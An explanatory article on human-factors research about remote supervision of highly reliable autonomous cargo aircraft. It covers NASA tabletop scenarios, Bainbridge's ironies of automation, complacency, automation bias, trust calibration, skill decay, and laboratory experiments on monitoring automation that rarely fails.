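# Complacency and skill decay when supervising highly reliable autonomous aircraft

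## What a remote supervisor does and what reliable autonomy changes

Uncrewed aircraft have no pilot on board and range from small delivery drones to cargo planes the size of a regional turboprop. Many still need someone on the ground to steer them or set every heading and altitude. Newer designs carry software that follows a route, avoids traffic and lands, while a person on the ground watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Operators like this because one person can then look after several aircraft. The worry is that a person who almost never steps in gets little practice at it, has little reason to keep checking, and may come to trust the aircraft too much. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this general problem of automation in 1983. How serious it is for uncrewed aircraft is an empirical question, and the answer affects how many aircraft one person should oversee, what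 training that person needs, and whether having a person there makes the flight any safer.

A *remote supervisor* oversees one or more self-flying aircraft from the ground and can intervene by sending commands. A *remote pilot* holds the legal or practical role of pilot from the ground, whether or not they steer by hand. One person can be both, and NASA's researchers often write "remote pilot" for people who would mostly supervise. In *one-to-many supervision*, or 1:N, one person oversees N aircraft at once; in m:N supervision, a team of m people shares N aircraft. Most of this flying happens *beyond visual line of sight* (BVLOS), where nobody controlling the aircraft can see it directly.

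### A shift with three cargo aircraft

The job of remotely supervising large cargo aircraft is still mostly hypothetical. Wolter, Davikoff and Rorie (2023) describe it in detail in *Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles (PAAV) Tabletop 4 Final Report*. In May 2022 they talked 13 specialists (six air traffic controllers, three commercial pilots, three remote pilots and a dispatcher) through 25 scenarios over eight days. Together, the scenarios describe a shift. In the cruise scenarios, one person supervises three aircraft, CARGO4, CARGO7 and CARGO12, in neighbouring sectors of airspace.

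A remote supervisor's work on a flight starts with the release. Whoever signs it accepts responsibility for the flight in its current condition, so the supervisor first checks the weather, the route and the state of the aircraft. Software could fill in much of the checklist, though the dispatcher pointed out that weather and ground delays would keep a human in the process. The aircraft could then taxi and take off by itself. NASA's *PAAV Concept Document* includes automatic taxi, take-off and landing among its proposed solutions.

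In cruise, the supervisor watches position, altitude, link status, weather and nearby traffic for each of three aircraft. Nobody could monitor three times the equipment used to fly a single uncrewed aircraft today, which one remote pilot estimated may include eight screens, a radio with twelve channels, two phones and three computers.

Talking to air traffic control is hard for a pilot supervising several aircraft, because three aircraft in three sectors can mean three controllers on three frequencies. The pilots thought they could handle a few aircraft on one frequency, but across several they doubted that they would hear every call or always reply on the right frequency. NASA's *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* treats routine voice contact as a potential barrier to m:N operations. The experimental m:N flights around Dallas mostly avoid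 the problem by using special airspace where operators do not routinely have to deal with controllers, according to Uncrewed Systems. Text messages would help too, but the pilots wanted to keep listening to the shared frequency so they could hear what everyone else was doing.

Then CARGO7, just out of a busy airport, meets a storm cell. The supervisor asks the controller for a way round, checks the new route and approves it. If the storm sat over the destination, the supervisor would approve a diversion to another airport in much the same way. Each aircraft carries a contingency plan to fly if its command link drops. The supervisor also needs to check that this plan still suits the new route, a step that a busy person could easily skip. In the scenario, the link drops during the deviation, and the supervisor can no longer command CARGO7, see its state or reach the controller through its radio.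 The aircraft then flies whatever contingency plan the supervisor loaded beforehand. The controllers disliked "canned" plans because several aircraft circling in one holding stack, all with the same plan and the same departure time, could leave together on the same path.

Traffic alerts leave the supervisor less time to respond. A detect-and-avoid system tracks nearby aircraft and issues either a caution (a manoeuvre may soon be necessary) or a warning (a manoeuvre is necessary now). For warnings, the pilots supported software that flies the manoeuvre if the supervisor does not respond within a set time. This is a form of *management by exception*, in which the automation acts unless the person vetoes it in time. The pilots also wanted to be able to override the manoeuvre and fly by hand.

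As CARGO4 nears its destination, the supervisor hands it to a colleague who handles arrivals. Supervisors would also hand over aircraft when they had too much to do. Wolter and Davikoff, in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, report that the pilots mostly preferred to keep aircraft with problems and hand over the healthy ones, since a colleague needs longer to understand a problem than to pick up a normal flight. They made an exception for crowded airspace near a big airport, where even a normal flight can take a long time to explain.

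These are opinions about an imagined job, and they lean toward heavy workloads because the researchers wanted to find out when the supervisor would have too much to do. Most real shifts would presumably involve far less work. The NASA-sponsored working group on these operations now lists both overload and underload among its concerns, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026).

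Better software also reduces some of these events more than others. Storms stay as common as they were, but software errors that the supervisor has to notice become rare. So a supervisor could approve reroutes all day, feel busy and well practised, and still have no practice at catching a bad reroute.

### Stick, autopilot, or neither

"Controlling an aircraft from the ground" covers three quite different jobs.

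| | Flying by stick | Commanding an autopilot | Supervising with no manual mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary work | Moves the controls, guided by instruments and video | Sets headings, altitudes, speeds or waypoints | Watches, approves plans, chooses among commands such as hold, reroute or land |
| Skills in regular use | Hand-eye and cognitive | Mostly cognitive | Cognitive, mainly when something happens |
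| What is left if the software errs | The person is already flying | Different settings, or the stick if the ground station has one | A different command |

*Hand-eye flying skills* are scanning instruments and moving the controls. *Cognitive flying skills* are tracking position, recalling procedures, diagnosing faults and deciding what comes next.

The last row of the table matters most. If an aircraft has no manual mode, its supervisor cannot rescue it by taking over the flying. The supervisor can only recognise the problem and choose a command that the designers provided, and that command works only if the link and the relevant software are still working. Decay in diagnostic skill therefore remains a problem even though decay in manual flying skill does not.

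Present-day experience mostly comes from the other two jobs, or from mixtures. The three remote pilots in the NASA tabletop had 6,085 hours of experience between them, including 5,800 on the MQ-9, a military aircraft that crews can fly by stick. This may partly explain why they wanted a manual override. In November 2024, Reliable Robotics had a remote pilot direct a Cessna Caravan along pre-approved paths in California. Aerospace Testing International notes that a safety pilot was aboard, so someone in the cockpit could still take the controls.

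### Complacency, bias, dependence, trust and skill decay

People use these words loosely, and often for each other.

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its failure risk warrants, so that failures are missed or noticed late. Suppose the position display for CARGO12 has been right for two years, and the supervisor stops comparing it with the independent radar feed. When the display freezes one night, nobody notices for twenty minutes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. On that account, a busy supervisor is at risk as well as an idle one. The *vigilance decrement*, by contrast, is a decline in detection with time on watch, and it can affect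 a person who has nothing else to do and no particular trust in the machine.

The phrase "than its failure risk warrants" is hard to apply to very reliable aircraft. It is sensible to check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one. Calling a supervisor complacent requires some idea of how often they should have checked, which depends on how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, how much worse a late response would make it, and what else needed attention. If failures are rare enough, the right amount of checking may be small, and a supervisor who misses one may still have acted reasonably.

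*Automation bias* is following an automated recommendation, or failing to act because none was given, despite available evidence that doing so is wrong. For example, a supervisor accepts the software's proposed diversion airport even though the weather map on the next screen shows a thunderstorm over it. The line between automation bias and complacency is blurry. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate the two by the kind of error the automation makes: wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. But under the definition above, a supervisor who sees two aircraft converging and does nothing because no alert sounded also shows automation bias. A workable test is whether the supervisor looked at the traffic display. One who never checked it was complacent, while one who saw the conflict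 and waited for the alert showed automation bias.

*Dependence* is a behavioural measure of how often an operator accepts what the automation does or recommends. A supervisor who accepts 49 of 50 proposed reroutes depends heavily on the software. Judging whether this is a mistake requires knowing how many of the 49 were good.

Trust is an attitude and can differ from behaviour, so an overloaded supervisor may accept a reroute without much confidence in it. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the automation is in a given situation. Controllers at the NASA tabletop, for example, had reservations about relying on automatic landing at a small towered airport after a lost link, because traffic there is unpredictable and the runway may be blocked. A supervisor with calibrated trust might readily rely on the same system at a quieter, more predictable airport. One way to help supervisors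 calibrate their trust is *transparency*, the extent to which a display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen.

*Skill decay* is the loss of learned skills or knowledge through lack of use. A supervisor who rehearsed the lost-link procedure in January may by November have to look up what the aircraft will do next. Regulators and companies usually address this in two ways. Under a *recency requirement*, a person must have performed a task within a set period before doing it operationally. A *recurrent check* is a periodic test of competence after initial qualification.

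Skill decay and complacency need different fixes. A supervisor whose skills have decayed may notice a failure immediately but not know what to do. Complacency can cause a supervisor to notice the failure too late, even if they know the procedure perfectly.

### Two ways of counting reliability

*Reliability* can mean either the share of cases or the share of flight hours in which the automation performs correctly, and confusing the two measures causes many problems.

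Laboratory experimenters usually measure an automated aid's reliability per decision. If a participant sees 100 of the aid's judgements and 88 are correct, the aid is 88% reliable, which is roughly the level some well-known experiments have used as their "high reliability" condition. Aviation engineers usually count failures per flight hour, and they aim for very low rates in the systems that matter most.

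Converting reliability per decision into failures per hour requires knowing how often the automation makes a decision. If it makes r decisions an hour and gets a share R of them right, it fails r × (1 − R) times an hour. At ten decisions an hour, an aid that is right 88% of the time fails 1.2 times an hour. To fail once in a million hours, the same aid would have to be right 99.99999% of the time.

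A participant using the 88% aid sees a dozen failures in a morning and learns what they look like. A supervisor who spends 1,500 hours a year on watch, with three aircraft always in the air, oversees 4,500 flight hours a year. At one failure per million flight hours, that supervisor would see a failure about once every 222 years on average, and would have about a 13% chance of seeing at least one in a thirty-year career. With twenty aircraft, the average wait falls to about 33 years.

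But a company whose fleet flies three million hours a year would have about three such failures annually. Someone has to deal with each of them, and for nearly all of those people it will be their first outside a simulator.

One in a million is an illustration, and any real figure needs a definition of "failure". Failures might include every malfunction, every lost link, or only the cases that the software cannot handle itself, and these can differ enormously in frequency. An average can also hide differences between conditions, since an aircraft might be superb in cruise but mediocre at small airports in bad weather.

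### The evidence, and what it cannot reach

The best evidence would come from watching supervisors of highly reliable aircraft at work for several years, but there is almost none because so few such jobs exist. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and flight operations, notes that US rules for small drones forbid one person to control more than one at a time without a waiver. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that a broader US rule for flights beyond visual line of sight, known as Part 108, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. For large aircraft, NASA's *PAAV Overview for RTCA SC228* assumed at least one remote pilot per aircraft. Aerospace America reports that when NASA researchers flew five drones at once, each supervisor monitored only one, and the researchers used simulation to study people monitoring several.

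So researchers have to reason from related cases. Laboratory experiments directly measure whether people check automated aids, but those aids fail far more often than highly reliable aircraft would. Multi-aircraft simulations are closer to the real task but last only hours or days. Airline pilots have spent whole careers with reliable automation, though they sit in the aircraft with controls in front of them. Studies of forgetting and training cover skill decay but mostly not complacency. Accident records document real events, but with earlier aircraft. Company plans and regulations set out what supervisors are supposed to do but don't show that they can do it. Safety models can use any failure rate, but they need an estimate of how well the human responds.

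The failure rate is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. A participant who supervises three simulated aircraft for two hours accumulates six flight hours, so staging even one failure makes the failure rate about 167,000 times the real rate of one per million flight hours. With failures left to chance at the real rate, it would take about 167,000 such sessions, on average, to see one. Some researchers, including Wickens and colleagues, imitate the real job much better by letting the automation work correctly many times and then studying the first failure. But this method yields only one first failure per participant, and the failure-free period before it is very short compared with the years a supervisor might spend without seeing anything go wrong.

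## The theoretical case that better automation weakens its supervisor

Years of uneventful supervision are hard to reproduce in an experiment, so much of the concern about them rests on an argument older than self-flying aircraft. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation can enlarge the problems with human operators that designers hope it will remove. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Most of its argument also applies to a remote supervisor, though the part about manual skill matters much less if the aircraft has no manual mode.

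### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The designer has not chosen these tasks to suit human abilities, so the operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of them and little support for doing them. The tasks are mostly monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

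Operators need manual skill to take over a plant from its automatic controls. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process from one steady level to another smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made the output swing around the target. She adds that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the feel for how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. The studies compare two groups and don't follow anyone losing a skill, so they provide little evidence of how fast this happens.

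A rusty operator also struggles to interpret the process, because an odd reading could come from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. A supervisor with no stick can't overcorrect like this, but after commanding a hold, they may still not know whether an unexpected turn is part of the hold or a result of the fault.

Bainbridge argues that people retrieve practical knowledge efficiently only if they use it often (retention studies have measured how quickly people lose it). She also argues that they acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, so they learn little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. A newcomer who only watches may therefore never learn what a veteran forgets by not practising.

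This is why she worried about later generations of operators. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, and there was some concern that they were relying on skills their successors would not have. Remote supervision could repeat the pattern. If companies first hire experienced pilots like those at NASA's tabletop exercise, the early safety record may make remote supervision look safer than it is. The record of people who have only ever supervised would be a better test. But the software will presumably have improved by then, so a steady accident rate could hide a decline in the supervisors' abilities.

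Another kind of knowledge, the operator's current picture of the process, disappears within minutes. It consists of predictions and decisions that an operator in active control has already worked out. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. Without it, someone who has to act quickly does so on minimal information. Annual training can't provide this picture because it is specific to each flight, and a supervisor of three aircraft needs three of them.

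Bainbridge also cites vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025), a commentary on later research, similarly argues that attention declines over time regardless of expertise or motivation, and that training doesn't overcome this. The half-hour figure fits a quiet night in cruise better than a shift full of reroutes. Alarms don't remove the need for monitoring, because someone has to notice when the alarm system fails, and operators are poor at checking something that has worked for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

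If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, even an attentive operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. A supervisor can see that a proposed route crosses a storm, but can't redo the fuel, traffic and terrain calculations in the few seconds before approving it. And if the designers installed the software because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the supervisor should overrule it when the two disagree.

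Taking over from automation is harder than ordinary work because something has already gone wrong. The situation probably calls for unusual actions, so the operator should ideally be more skilled and less busy than average. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, cite the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a case where the automation itself caused the emergency. Software the pilots did not know about pushed the nose down, and the manufacturer had insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no extra training.

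Bainbridge finally argues that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Their operators almost never have to intervene, so the employer has to supply the practice that frequent alarms would otherwise provide in normal work. Simulators help with known faults but can't simulate unknown ones, so she says that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

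That last problem gets worse for an aircraft with no manual mode. Hollnagel and Dekker point out that a machine can respond properly only to inputs its designers defined in advance. Given anything else, it may do nothing, fall back to a default state, or misread the input and malfunction. A supervisor could diagnose a novel fault correctly, think of a good response, and find that no available command produces it.

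Some evidence in Bainbridge's own paper favours automation. She reports a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot described shallower planning when the environment was abnormal, but more planning when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Johannsen and Rouse thought the autopilot had freed the pilots to think. A supervisor whose aircraft keeps flying safely while they work on a problem would have the same advantage.

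### How often a supervisor would intervene

Suppose a supervisor oversees three airborne aircraft for 1,000 hours a year, and an event needing intervention occurs once per 10,000 aircraft-hours. Over 3,000 aircraft-hours a year, the supervisor handles 0.3 events, or one every 3.3 years on average. If the aircraft become ten times more reliable, the average wait becomes 33 years, which is most of a career. In general, a supervisor who oversees N airborne aircraft for H hours a year, each with λ events per hour, handles H × N × λ events a year.

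The rates here are only illustrative, but the effect of raising N doesn't depend on them much.

| Aircraft per supervisor | Average wait at one event per 10,000 aircraft-hours | Average wait at one event per 100,000 aircraft-hours | Attention available per aircraft, if shared equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 years | 100 years | 60 minutes an hour |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 33 years | 20 minutes an hour |
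| 10 | 1 year | 10 years | 6 minutes an hour |
| 30 | 4 months | 3.3 years | 2 minutes an hour |

If the supervisor watches 30 aircraft instead of 3, the tenfold gain in reliability no longer reduces practice at handling faults, because the supervisor again sees an event every 3.3 years. But each aircraft now gets two minutes of attention an hour instead of twenty, so the supervisor will know much less about the current state of whichever one fails.

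Even the restored practice is less useful than it looks. If the events come in ten equally common kinds, the supervisor of 30 highly reliable aircraft would see each kind about once every 33 years. Real events would also cluster, because one storm or network outage can affect many aircraft, so a supervisor could go a decade without an event and then have five in an afternoon.

A company can use simulation to compensate for how rarely real events occur. Ten simulated events a year would outnumber the 0.3 real ones by 33 to 1. This should help more with diagnosis and procedures than with noticing problems, since a trainee in a simulator expects something to go wrong.

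### Attention and trust

Bainbridge says that operators will not effectively monitor a system that has worked for a long time, but she says little about why. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains that when tasks compete, operators shift their attention to the ones that seem to need it more. A supervisor guiding CARGO7 around a storm looks less at CARGO12, which is cruising normally, as it always has. The supervisor isn't being lazy, and each uneventful flight makes the choice look more sensible.

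The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias persisted despite training and instructions, and it affected teams as well as individuals. So hiring experienced pilots or putting a second person in the control room may not solve the problem.

Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that attentional capacity shrinks when workload falls. This would explain why someone with almost nothing to do performs badly, which competition for attention does not. If they are right, a supervisor who has had a quiet night has less capacity available when a fault appears, even with no other task competing for it. Both accounts may be true on different shifts, but they have different implications for staffing, because taking side tasks away from a supervisor should help if competition is the problem and could hurt if underload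 is.

Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides how much people rely on a system when complexity and unexpected situations make complete understanding impractical. They distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that could do the job. Good design should therefore aim for calibrated trust, which matches the automation's capabilities, rather than as much trust as possible.

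A remote supervisor probably cannot calibrate trust from experience, though. The supervisor with three aircraft oversees 3,000 aircraft-hours a year. If events arrive independently at one per 10,000 hours, the chance of a year with none is about 74%. At one per 100,000 hours, it is about 97%. A clean year is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely with the better aircraft, so the supervisor learns almost nothing from it about which one they are watching. Their trust has to come mostly from other sources, such as fleet data, training, or what colleagues say. It may also be slow to fall after a software update makes the aircraft worse.

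### Is complacency a valid concept?

The human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that people infer complacency too readily from missed failures. An operator who divides attention perfectly among several displays will still miss things, so a miss alone doesn't prove that the operator checked too rarely. They also objected to the blame that the word "complacency" carries, writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (reproduced in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

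A simple model of checking supports the first point. Suppose each look at an aircraft causes a loss c by taking attention from other work, failures occur λ times an hour, and an unnoticed failure causes a loss k an hour. If the supervisor looks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average. The total loss per hour is c/T + λkT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2c/λk). Making failures ten times rarer lengthens the best interval by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

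If faults become ten times rarer and the best interval between checks rises from 10 minutes to 32, the chance of catching a fault that must be noticed within five minutes falls from 50% to about 16%, even though the supervisor is checking as often as they should. The total number of missed faults would still be about six times lower, because there are so many fewer faults to miss.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reached a different result for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In that model, the best sampling strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied it to earlier experimental data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with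 complacency as the explanation. The two models differ on whether reliability should affect checking at all, so whether an operator is judged complacent can depend on which penalties the modeller includes.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further and used complacency as their main example of a folk model. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a big idea into parts that researchers can measure. They also thought these models resist falsification and spread to situations they were never meant to cover. The explanation can become circular if an investigator says that a supervisor missed a frozen display because of complacency, and the only evidence of complacency is that the supervisor missed it.

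The charge that "complacency" is overused also looks fair. Aerossurance lists examples of investigators and pilots applying the word to a risky night helicopter flight, a miscalculated take-off and an organisation's approach to sports parachuting. In a British rail safety review of accidents and incidents involving track workers, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of cases. We can't learn much about how people monitor automation from such a broad category.

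Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on), mental workload and trust through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, supplemented by computational models. They also argued that these constructs are distinct from performance and that experiments can falsify claims about them. This answers the general charge fairly well, especially for trust, but the three concepts they defend do not include complacency, the critics' main example.

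*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computational model, based on neural network principles, that reproduces the basic complacency effect. It also reproduces the effects of varying the automation's reliability, changing the task's complexity and returning control to the operator from time to time. The model is specific enough to be falsified, but reproducing known results is weaker evidence than predicting new ones.

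Complacency seems defensible as a description of behaviour, provided the researcher measures checking directly and states how much checking the situation warranted. It is much weaker as a diagnosis made after an accident. Dekker and Hollnagel, two of the concept's sharpest critics, recommended paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance, which fits the behavioural version fairly well. Bainbridge's argument doesn't depend on whether complacency is a valid concept. Her paper never uses the word "complacency", and Dekker and Hollnagel later built on her ironies.

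### What changes if the aircraft can save itself

Researchers can test the claims that skills fade, that supervisors are slow to build a picture of the situation and that their attention wanders, whether or not anyone's safety depends on the supervisor. The claims that takeovers are hard and training is expensive matter for safety only to the extent that the supervisor is the last defence, without whom the aircraft will not reach a safe state.

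Bainbridge thought a process should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap, but she gave an aircraft in the air as an example of something that operators or automation must stabilise instead. This distinction is less clear for newer aircraft. A small drone that can land itself in an empty field can be shut down almost as simply as such a process. A loaded cargo aircraft still needs a runway, but software that can divert and land it without help provides a slower form of shutdown.

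The right response to a failure also depends on how much time is available. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system. For somewhat slower failures, she suggested drilled responses to gain time, which require frequent practice on a realistic simulator. With several minutes available, a person may be able to work out what is happening. A remote supervisor can't intervene in either of these ways while the command link is down.

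So a company could avoid much of the training by showing that its aircraft copes safely without help. It would then need another reason to employ the supervisor, such as handling diversions efficiently or preventing more accidents than their mistakes cause. Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. The public may well feel this way about cargo aircraft, but that would justify having someone in the control room even if they could do very little.

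## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation that rarely fails

Bainbridge expected people to monitor reliable automation poorly. In an early laboratory test of this, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) gave people a simulated air traffic control task with an automated aid that sometimes failed, and found no reliable sign of complacency. This was probably because the participants had only one task, so nothing competed for their attention.

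### The 1993 experiment

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments in which 40 participants used a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. When participants had several tasks, they kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by switching pumps, while automation monitored the engine gauges for faults. Participants had to catch any fault the automation missed.

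*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first of these experiments. The experiment had 24 participants, and 16 faults occurred in every ten-minute block. Normally the automation detected a fault, lit a red warning and fixed it within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the only clue was a pointer fluctuating around the wrong part of its scale. The participant had ten seconds to notice this and press the right key.

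Half the participants had automation of constant reliability. For some of them it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (88%), and for the others it caught nine (56%, although the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey gives 52%). For the remaining participants, reliability alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. The automation's average reliability over the experiment was the same in the constant and varying conditions.

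When people monitored automation alongside other tasks, they detected 33% of its failures if its reliability was constant and 82% if it varied. This gap appeared after only about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people detected about 97% of failures whether or not reliability varied, so the failures were easy enough to see if people looked.

For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned the automation off to simulate a total failure, so it missed every fault. People who had used constant automation got better at catching faults but never caught as many as the others.

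The researchers' explanation was that people form a fixed opinion of a device when they first use it, and that repeated encounters of the same kind reinforce the opinion. Varying reliability keeps the opinion from becoming fixed. This is a problem for remote supervision because a very reliable aircraft behaves almost identically from one shift to the next, and nobody would deliberately make its software less reliable at times to keep the supervisor alert.

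The experiment gives only limited evidence about how the level of reliability affects monitoring. Its large effect came from whether reliability was constant, and people whose automation caught 14 faults per block did not monitor significantly worse than people whose automation caught nine. But with only about six people at each constant level, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

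Second, the researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, but also that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it. Someone who rarely looked at the gauges was partly doing as instructed. This may explain why detection in the constant condition was as low as 33%, but it can't explain the gap between the two conditions, since participants in both received the same instructions.

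The share of faults that both the automation and the person miss depends on how many the automation catches as well as on the human detection rate. If the automation catches a share R of faults and the person catches a share d of the rest, the share missed by both is (1 − R) × (1 − d). Applying the average detection rates to each kind of automation gives a rough comparison.

| Automation | Faults it catches | Remaining faults the person catches | Faults nobody catches |
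| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, low | 56% | 33% | 29% |
| Constant, high | 88% | 33% | 8% |
| Varying | 72% on average | 82% | 5% |
| Hypothetical, with an inattentive person | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The varying automation caught fewer faults than the constant high-reliability automation, but the person made up the difference. Complacency can therefore cancel out an improvement in automation, at least at these reliability levels. As the last row shows, automation that catches more than about 95% of faults does better alone than the person and automation together did in the varying condition. The comparison treats all faults as equally serious, which they would not be on an aircraft.

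### What happens as failures become rarer

Other experiments varied reliability more directly. May, Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1993 that people detected more automation failures when the automation was less reliable. But even when it was quite unreliable, they did worse than people who monitored manually. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later tested 120 non-pilots at three levels of reliability, after 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation, and found more complacency when reliability was constant and high. Bagheri and Jamieson's experiments in 2004 also linked high reliability to complacency, particularly when participants had no explanation for the aid's behavior.

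These results support the claim that the level of reliability matters, despite the null result in the 1992 report. But participants in this kind of experiment still see many failures, about 12 an hour even with the more reliable automation in the 1993 experiment.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, which is closer to the situation of a supervisor facing a first real failure. About half the participants who were doing several tasks detected the failure.

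More participants caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. This was true both of people who had several tasks and of people who had only a simple monitoring task, but people who had a single, more complex monitoring task did equally well early and late. Competition between tasks can't explain the decline in people who had only the simple task. Their results look more like a vigilance decrement, or like the underload that Young and Stanton describe.

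In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tried to test monitoring at more realistic levels of reliability. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft manually while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Participants monitored much less well at the realistic levels of reliability, and they got worse as they gained experience with the system. They also performed worse when the monitoring tasks were more demanding.

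The decline with experience is probably the most worrying result for remote supervision, since people got worse at monitoring with practice instead of learning how to do it. Three sessions are very little experience compared with years on the job, so it is unclear whether the decline would continue or level off. "Realistic" is also a relative term in a laboratory, where nobody can wait years for a failure.

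Trust rose with reliability in both studies, while monitoring got worse. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation reporting two very similar studies, adds that operators who expressed more trust and confidence in automation, and who used it more, monitored worse overall. These results fit the idea that trust reduces checking but don't prove it, because reliability could separately raise trust and reduce checking, and people who trust automation more may differ in other ways.

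### Are some people more prone to complacency?

If complacency were mainly a personality trait, companies could try to select supervisors who don't have it. Researchers built the Complacency Potential Rating Scale for this purpose. It asks about attitudes to everyday automation such as cash machines. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a 2001 study in which Prinzel and colleagues gave the scale to 40 undergraduates. In two 40-minute sessions, the students then monitored automation for failures while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Those who scored above the median on the scale did worse at monitoring.

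But they also did worse at tracking, which they controlled manually. If they had trusted the automation and moved their attention elsewhere, their tracking should have improved or stayed the same. Their complacency scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, and fairly strongly (0.60) with one about proneness to boredom. The complacency scale may measure general inattentiveness as much as attitudes to automation. A company might still want to screen for inattentiveness, but a sample of 40 students is too small to justify rejecting applicants based on this test.

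Gawron also describes experiments by Riley in which participants could choose whether to let a computer sort characters into letters and numbers while they corrected the position of a marker. Only 35% of students used the automation under normal conditions, rising to 50% when workload was high, and the proportion did not fall after the automation failed. In a follow-on experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

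### Noticing that automation has become worse

Most of these experiments test whether someone notices an individual failure. A supervisor may also need to notice that a good system has become less reliable, perhaps after a software update or a change in operating conditions. Tan and colleagues study this problem in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* by reanalysing data from a 2026 experiment. Sixty people used decision aids that started out 75% or 90% reliable. Reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without announcement, and the aids' errors were either false alarms or misses.

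The reanalysis models how the probability of reporting a problem grows with the size of the drop after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 decisions. The detection threshold is the drop at which half the people would have reported a problem. This measure is useful because it separates the size of a change from how long people have had to notice it. Tan and colleagues point out that operators have to infer the change from occasional, partly random errors while continuing with the task.

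Missing the smaller drop does not necessarily show complacency, because even a perfectly attentive person would find it hard to detect. Over 100 decisions, an aid that is 90% reliable makes 10 errors on average, and one that has fallen to 85% makes 15. Someone who counted every error and reported a problem at the 15th would raise a false alarm about 7% of the time when reliability had not changed, and would miss about 46% of real drops.

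A supervisor of highly reliable aircraft might see no errors before or after the change, so only fleet data would probably reveal it. Those data would not help the supervisor recognise a particular failure as it happens.

### More automation and worse failures

Automation can improve by doing more of the job as well as by becoming more reliable. Of two equally reliable systems, one might only highlight a storm while the other chooses a new route and flies it. Researchers call how much of the job a system does its *degree of automation*. They often divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation that covers later stages, or needs less human involvement within a stage, has a higher degree.

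In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps when it works and hurts when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

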